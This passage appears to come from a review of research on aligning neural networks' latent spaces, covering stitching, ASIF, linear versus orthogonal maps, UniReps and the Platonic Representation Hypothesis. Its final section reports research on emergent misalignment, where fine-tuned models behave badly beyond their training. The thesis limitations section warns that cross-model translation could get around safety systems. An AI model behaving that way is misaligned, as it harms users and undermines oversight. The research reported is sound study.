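For pairs of identical networks, the new method gave stitched accuracies of 96.6% on MNIST, 72.8% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on CIFAR-100. Procrustes alignment with 1,024 known pairs gave 96.8%, 73.5% and 34.5%. This is strong evidence that such networks share a geometry, because the shape of the data alone was nearly enough to find the right rotation. Latent functional maps without anchors gave only 28%, 20% and 1%. But the new method takes about an hour per pair of spaces, and it often still needs anchors for word vectors and for CLIP, OpenAI's model that places images and text in one space.

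### Connecting images and text

ASIF, which Norelli and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, uses relative representations to link an image encoder to a text encoder without training the two together. It links them through a collection of captioned images, which serve as parallel anchors.

To label a new photograph, ASIF compares it with all the images in a collection of captioned images and compares each candidate label with all the captions. A photograph of a dog on a beach should resemble the collection's pictures of dogs and beaches, and the right label should resemble the captions of those pictures. ASIF therefore chooses the label whose list of similarities best matches the photograph's. Adding or deleting captioned images changes the model without training.

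ASIF keeps only a small part of each list, so the collection can contain 1.6 million pairs. Maiorca says the results are competitive with CLIP's, though ASIF uses a fraction of the training data. He also says that CLIP remains better when captioned images are plentiful, and that ASIF depends on the collection covering the subject.

Direct translation can also connect images and text. Maiorca and colleagues fitted orthogonal maps between text and image encoders using 2,000 pairs from a dataset of news articles with photographs. Some classifiers trained on the photographs were more accurate on translated text than on photographs. The researchers attribute this to the language models' broader training data, but an article's text probably also contains more information about its topic than its photograph does.

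### Are plain linear maps better?

In *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, Lähner and Moeller (2024) developed direct translation at the same time as the Rome group but disagreed about which map to use. They argued that a linear map relates separately trained latent spaces, and that a rigid map (a rotation and a shift) often fits badly. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of the first UniReps workshop, whose editors included Fumero, Rodolà and Locatello.

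They trained small autoencoders on MNIST and paired encoders and decoders from different runs. With 100 latent dimensions and 300 anchors, the reconstruction error was 0.478 for a linear map and 0.517 for a rigid one, compared with 0.473 for an unstitched autoencoder. Autoencoders trained from the start on relative representations had an error of 0.495 after stitching. Across ten combinations of latent size and number of anchors, the linear map's error was lower than that of these relative autoencoders in seven and higher in the other three.

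The differences were larger between networks of different designs. When they connected a convolutional encoder to a decoder from a fully connected network, using pictures of clothing, the error was 0.162 with a linear map, 0.249 with relative representations and 0.355 with a rigid map. All three errors are well above the 0.058 that the second network achieved on its own.

Lähner and Moeller's comparison with relative representations has some weaknesses. They describe the original method as using Euclidean distance, although it used cosine similarity. They also tested a version with a frozen encoder and a newly trained decoder, and it performed so badly across designs that they suspected a bug in their code. These problems do not affect their comparison between linear and rigid maps.

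*Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (Kucukahmetler, Hemmann et al., 2026) describes the result as showing that simple linear maps can rival anchor-based methods. This is slightly misleading, because Lähner and Moeller also used anchors to fit their maps. Their approach does avoid training a new decoder. They also tried replacing the anchors with each digit class's average latent vector, but with ten latent dimensions this raised the linear map's error from about 0.56 to 0.70.

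In the Rome group's experiments with pretrained encoders, the orthogonal map beat the linear one on all nine datasets, and Maiorca and colleagues concluded that the true relation between the latent spaces is mostly orthogonal. But the linear map's extra flexibility is unlikely to explain its worse results, because every linear map is also an affine map, and the affine map stayed within about three points of the orthogonal one or beat it.

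A better explanation is that the linear map had too few anchors. The Rome group used about as many anchors as dimensions, so least squares could fit the anchors almost perfectly, including their noise, and then do badly on everything else. In Fumero and Pegoraro's word-vector experiment, for example, the linear map scored 0.77 with 150 anchors but 0.01 with 300, the usual number of dimensions for these word vectors. Lähner and Moeller used at least twice as many anchors as dimensions in their tests with randomly chosen anchors.

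The group's autoencoder experiment supports this explanation. It used 1,000 anchors for 500 dimensions, and the linear map did slightly better than the orthogonal one. On MNIST, the average cosine similarity between translated vectors and their targets was 0.94 for the affine map, 0.92 for the linear map and 0.90 for the orthogonal map. Maiorca and colleagues agree that orthogonal maps are too restrictive for image autoencoders, although the reconstructed images were almost equally good with all three maps.

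Their argument that pretrained encoders differ mostly by a rotation is also weaker than it looks. As evidence, they report that replacing the fitted linear map with a nearby orthogonal one reduced accuracy only slightly, but on TREC accuracy fell from 74% to 57%. Rescaling each coordinate before fitting seems to matter little, though it can remove some uneven stretching that a rotation alone could not. When they scaled each vector to length 1 instead, the orthogonal map's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 71% to 68% on CIFAR-100.

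A rotation is therefore often a good approximation, and it is the safer choice when anchors are scarce. With plenty of anchors, a more flexible map can do better. *SEMASIA* (2026), a benchmark for alignment methods, recommends quickly comparing methods on the models in question instead of choosing one on theoretical grounds.

### Limitations in Maiorca's thesis

In the final chapter of his thesis, Maiorca says all these methods require networks that have learned overlapping content. He expects networks trained on unrelated subjects not to align, but he doesn't test this in the thesis.

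He also discusses a warning from Smith and colleagues (2025) that successful stitching does not prove two representations are similar, since a decoder needs only the information relevant to its task. He replies that this problem is greatest when researchers train the connection to perform well on the task, whereas his group mostly used zero-shot stitching or compared the latent spaces directly. This answers only part of the objection. In the relative geodesic experiments, the classifier version reached 96% stitching accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its mean reciprocal rank for matching individual images was 0.05, so the method detected little similarity between the networks beyond the ten classes.

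Latent functional maps are sensitive to the number of patterns one keeps, and nobody knows how to choose that number without extensive trials. They also assume that every point in one space has a counterpart in the other. Maiorca expects the amount of computation to become a problem for the largest models, since relative representations grow with the number of anchors and latent functional maps require heavy calculations on large graphs. He also warns that people could use translation between models to get around safety systems or copy a proprietary model's abilities.

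The thesis contains no formal theory of why networks that learn similar content should end up with similar geometry. Maiorca lists several results that such a theory would need, including a bound on the alignment error and conditions under which training makes two latent spaces converge.

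## The UniReps workshops and the question they ask

The UniReps organizers are looking for the theory that Maiorca's thesis lacks. In *Preface of UniReps*, Fumero, Rodolá and colleagues (2024) said the first workshop aimed to discover "why, when and how distinct learning processes yield similar representations", and how far researchers can unify them. These processes include those in brains as well as in artificial networks.

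### Three editions at NeurIPS

| Year | Date and place | Organizers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 December, New Orleans | Marco Fumero, Clémentine Dominé, Emanuele Rodolà, Francesco Locatello, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Mathilde Caron |
| 2024 | 14 December, Vancouver | Marco Fumero, Clémentine Dominé, Zorah Lähner, Luca Moschella, Donato Crisostomi, Kimberly Stachenfeld |
| 2025 | 6 December, San Diego | Marco Fumero, Clémentine Dominé, Zorah Lähner, Alex Williams, Bo Zhao |

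Only Fumero and Dominé, who comes from computational neuroscience at University College London (UCL), appear as organizers in all three years. But all six people who wrote the founding paper have helped at some point. Rodolà, Locatello and Fumero organized the first edition, and Fumero and colleagues thank Moschella and Norelli for their work on it as chairs. Maiorca helped during the 2025 event, according to the workshop's site (UniReps, 2025). Irene Cannistraci, first author of the Rome paper on combining several similarity measures, co-edited the 2025 proceedings, although the site doesn't list her as an organizer.

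Two later organizers published at the workshop before joining. Lähner, who joined in 2024, had argued in the first proceedings that rotations often fit badly. Williams joined in 2025. The year before, he had co-written the best proceedings paper, on what similarity measures imply about the information that can be decoded from a network, and had received an honourable mention for another paper.

About 800 people attended the first edition in person. The second had over 1,000 participants, 106 submissions, 25 proceedings papers and 181 reviewers (UniReps, 2024). The third had 205 submissions, 30 proceedings papers and 281 reviewers (UniReps, 2025). The 205 include blog posts and posters of conference papers, so the two submission totals may not be directly comparable.

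### How much of the agenda came from Rome?

The two Rome theses describe latent communication as a central theme of UniReps. This is the group's own claim, and the workshop's documents only partly support it.

The 2023 preface divides the subject into three questions. "When" covers the patterns in which similar representations arise, including the transformations that relate them. "Why" covers causes, and "what for" covers uses such as stitching networks together, reusing their parts or merging several models into one. The organizers kept this division two years later in UniReps' *Call For Papers*. The "when" and "what for" questions closely match the Rome research, but Lenc and Vedaldi were stitching networks in 2014, so the inclusion of stitching is weak evidence that the Rome research influenced the list. Neither document mentions latent space communication when it sets out the workshop's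 aims.

The "why" question draws more on other fields. It covers learning dynamics (how representations change during training) and identifiability (whether the data and training objective determine a single representation, apart from simple changes such as a linear map). The list of organizers is probably the clearest sign of Rome's influence.

Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists have played a large part in UniReps from the beginning. The 2023 speakers included Andrew Saxe, who studies learning in brains and machines, and Thomas Griffiths, who works on human cognition. Going by the titles in the 2024 *Proceedings of UniReps*, at least seven papers use brain recordings or scans, while only one is about relative representations. That year's prize for the best extended abstract went to a study that used brain scans to examine language models. The 2025 volume, *UniReps*, has papers on the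 mouse visual cortex and the retina, along with one on model stitching. In September 2025 the organizers held a meetup with UCL's NeuroAI group, and UniReps advertised the event as placing more emphasis on neuroscience.

Neuroscience also gave the field one of its standard measuring tools, representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA takes the distances between every pair of inputs in one system, does the same in another, and correlates the two lists. It never compares the systems' coordinates, so one can be a brain and the other a network. RSA is close to Olah's tables of distances and to the reasoning behind relative representations. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the neuroscientists who introduced RSA, spoke at the 2025 workshop.

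### The 2026 session and the speaker series

On 25 May 2026, the UniReps organizers announced plans for another NeurIPS edition and asked for reviewers (UniReps, *Call for Program Committee*, 2026). But UniReps is not among the 102 workshops on the preliminary list that NeurIPS (2026) published on 10 August. The list does include NeurReps, a separate workshop on symmetry and geometry.

UniReps has instead scheduled a two-hour session in Paris on 8 December 2026. It is part of the UnConference, a one-day gathering run by ELLIS (2026), the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, just before the Paris part of NeurIPS. The session's seven organizers include Fumero, Dominé and Lähner.

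The group also runs a monthly online speaker series with ELLIS. Each session pairs a broad talk by a senior researcher with a short one by an early-career researcher. In October 2025, for example, two researchers from Meta discussed how closely the company's image model DINOv3 matches the human brain. Other sessions have had little to do with similar representations. The published 2026 programme includes talks on compressing language models and on pricing algorithms that learn to collude.

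### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola gave the best-known answer to the workshop's question in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and the hypothesis treats a photograph and its caption as two shadows of the same scene.

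The hypothesis is broader than the Rome group's core assumption, since it applies across types of data and predicts that representations will become more similar. It is also less specific, because it doesn't require the representations to be related by a rotation.

Huh and colleagues tested it with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image they found the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's latent space, and for its caption the ten nearest neighbours in a language model's. The score for that pair, called mutual nearest-neighbour agreement, is

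s = |A ∩ B| / k,

where A and B are the two sets of neighbours and k is their size, here ten. Neighbours picked at random would score about 0.01 on average. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, which the researchers took as a sign of convergence.

Papers in this literature often cite the founding paper on relative representations. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), for instance, cites it as a reason for comparing neighbours instead of coordinates. Some researchers now treat convergence as established. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

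### Correcting the measurements

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measures used to detect it. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities across all inputs. Simon Kornblith, who spoke at the first UniReps workshop, proposed CKA in 2019.

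Wide networks get high CKA scores partly by accident. Take n inputs and two unrelated representations with d₁ and d₂ dimensions, each with unit variance in every direction. The covariances between their coordinates should all be near zero, but with limited data the expected sum of their squares is

d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

This grows with the number of dimensions, and a positive score remains even after normalization. Depth is also a problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance.

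To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what scores arise without any real relationship. If τ is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.20.

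They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on Procrustes alignment, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, so it isn't clear that better language models are closer to being rotated copies of vision models. The correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. Better language models matched vision models more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

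Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge only on which inputs are near each other. They call this a refinement, because full convergence would also imply that networks agree on this.

### Fifteen million images

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt even the agreement about neighbours. With only 1,024 images to choose from, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and two models can pick the same ones because there are no better options. In a large collection, the models may make different but reasonable choices. For a photograph of a car, a vision model may find a different car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in another pose.

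The researchers kept the original 1,024 queries and enlarged the collection of possible neighbours. With DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and the language model OpenLLaMA, agreement over ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. The largest collection came from the wider web, where captions are often poor, but agreement had already fallen sharply with a million Wikipedia images. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the local agreement Gröger's team found was really agreement about broad categories.

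A score of 0.008 is still far above chance. Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times chance, although choosing ten neighbours out of 15 million would make it roughly 12,000 times. They reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a high ratio with under 1% overlap shows only partial agreement.

They also tested 55 language models to see whether better ones still agree more with vision models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models did not follow the earlier trend, and the old trend line predicted their agreement worse than guessing their average would. The trend partly continued on the two language benchmarks from the 2024 paper.

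To test whether captions simply leave out too much, the researchers had an AI model write descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet images. Longer descriptions helped, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words, where the RSA scores between vision and language models were only 51% to 58% of those between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. However, among images of the same class, where only details differ, the scores reached 77% to 85% of those between two vision models, which fits this conclusion poorly.

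Their results are less damaging to the Rome group's main findings than to the Platonic hypothesis. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, and most of the Rome experiments connect models of the same kind. ASIF links images to text, but choosing the right label for a photograph may require only the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept. They mention relative representations among the results that people often take as evidence of convergence, but object that these come from restricted settings.

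### Can training produce convergence?

The strongest recent case for the hypothesis is *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), by Randall Balestriero, a speaker at UniReps 2025, and Yann LeCun. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. Balestriero and LeCun present a theorem that JEPAs trained separately on different types of data learn the same representation, up to one rotation, if the two views in each training pair are observations of the same scene. The Rome group assumed almost exactly this relation, but in the theorem it follows from how the networks are trained.

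They argue that ordinary language models are a kind of JEPA with poor views, because the parts of a document don't usually describe one scene. In their experiments, training with good views needed 42 times fewer samples to reach the same agreement with vision models. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters agreed with two image encoders better than any language model they tested did, including ones with up to 72 billion parameters. A single rotation between separately trained encoders was enough to build a working image captioner.

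Two papers soon challenged the proof, both in November 2026: *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* and A. Xu's *Good Views Are Not Enough*, which gives counterexamples for one type of JEPA. The experimental results do not depend on the proof, but they show only that a suitable training method can produce convergence, not that models converge by themselves as they grow. On ordinary language models, Balestriero and LeCun are closer to the critics than their title suggests, since they call next-token prediction a remarkably inefficient route to shared representations.

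Learning may also explain less of the similarity between representations than it appears to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Its explanation is that the models are similar partly because they share a design, and that training makes them less alike. However, a model's width can inflate CKA, so the figure for untrained models may be partly an artefact. Shared design also can't easily explain similarities between vision models and language models.

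### Brains as a test

Brains are a harder test because they share neither design nor training method with artificial networks. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the similarities in 162 vision models into a small number of dimensions and counted how often each recurred. The widely shared dimensions were easier to interpret and had more to do with what an image shows. Models with more of them better predicted activity in the macaque visual cortex and people's similarity judgments. This supports a common core, but neither a model's size nor its performance explained why the shared dimensions emerged, although the Platonic hypothesis gives both an important role.

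In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) thinks vision networks and brains are not converging. Networks explain only about half of the variation in the activity of neurons in high-level visual cortex, and this share has barely changed in ten years. Several studies have found that the most accurate image classifiers predict these neurons' activity worse than somewhat less accurate ones do. Predicting a network's activity from a brain's is also harder than the reverse, which suggests that networks represent features brains do not.

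Mineault reconciles this with evidence for shared dimensions by pointing out that common measures give most weight to the directions in which the data vary most. A small shared core can therefore produce a high score even if each network has many other dimensions of its own. Smith and colleagues similarly warn that successful stitching can prove little.

### Links to AI safety

Some UniReps topics overlap with safety research, though UniReps does not present itself as a safety workshop. The 2025 call for papers included mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify which internal parts of a network produce a given behaviour. The topics suggested in 2023 did not include it.

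*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, an extended abstract by Eric Zhang, Daniel Aarao Reis Arturi and colleagues, received an honourable mention in 2025. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated situations too. The abstract is about the directions that such models' weight changes share across training tasks. This applies the workshop's question to weights instead of latent vectors. If the overlap is general, it might help researchers recognize harmful weight changes from training data they haven't seen.

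Maiorca and Locatello also co-authored *Head Pursuit*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper about attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. The researchers rank heads by how strongly they relate to a chosen concept and edit the highest-ranked ones. Editing about 1% of the heads was enough to suppress or strengthen a concept in the output, and in one test this made a model's text less toxic. The method works within a single model, so it doesn't require different models to share a geometry.
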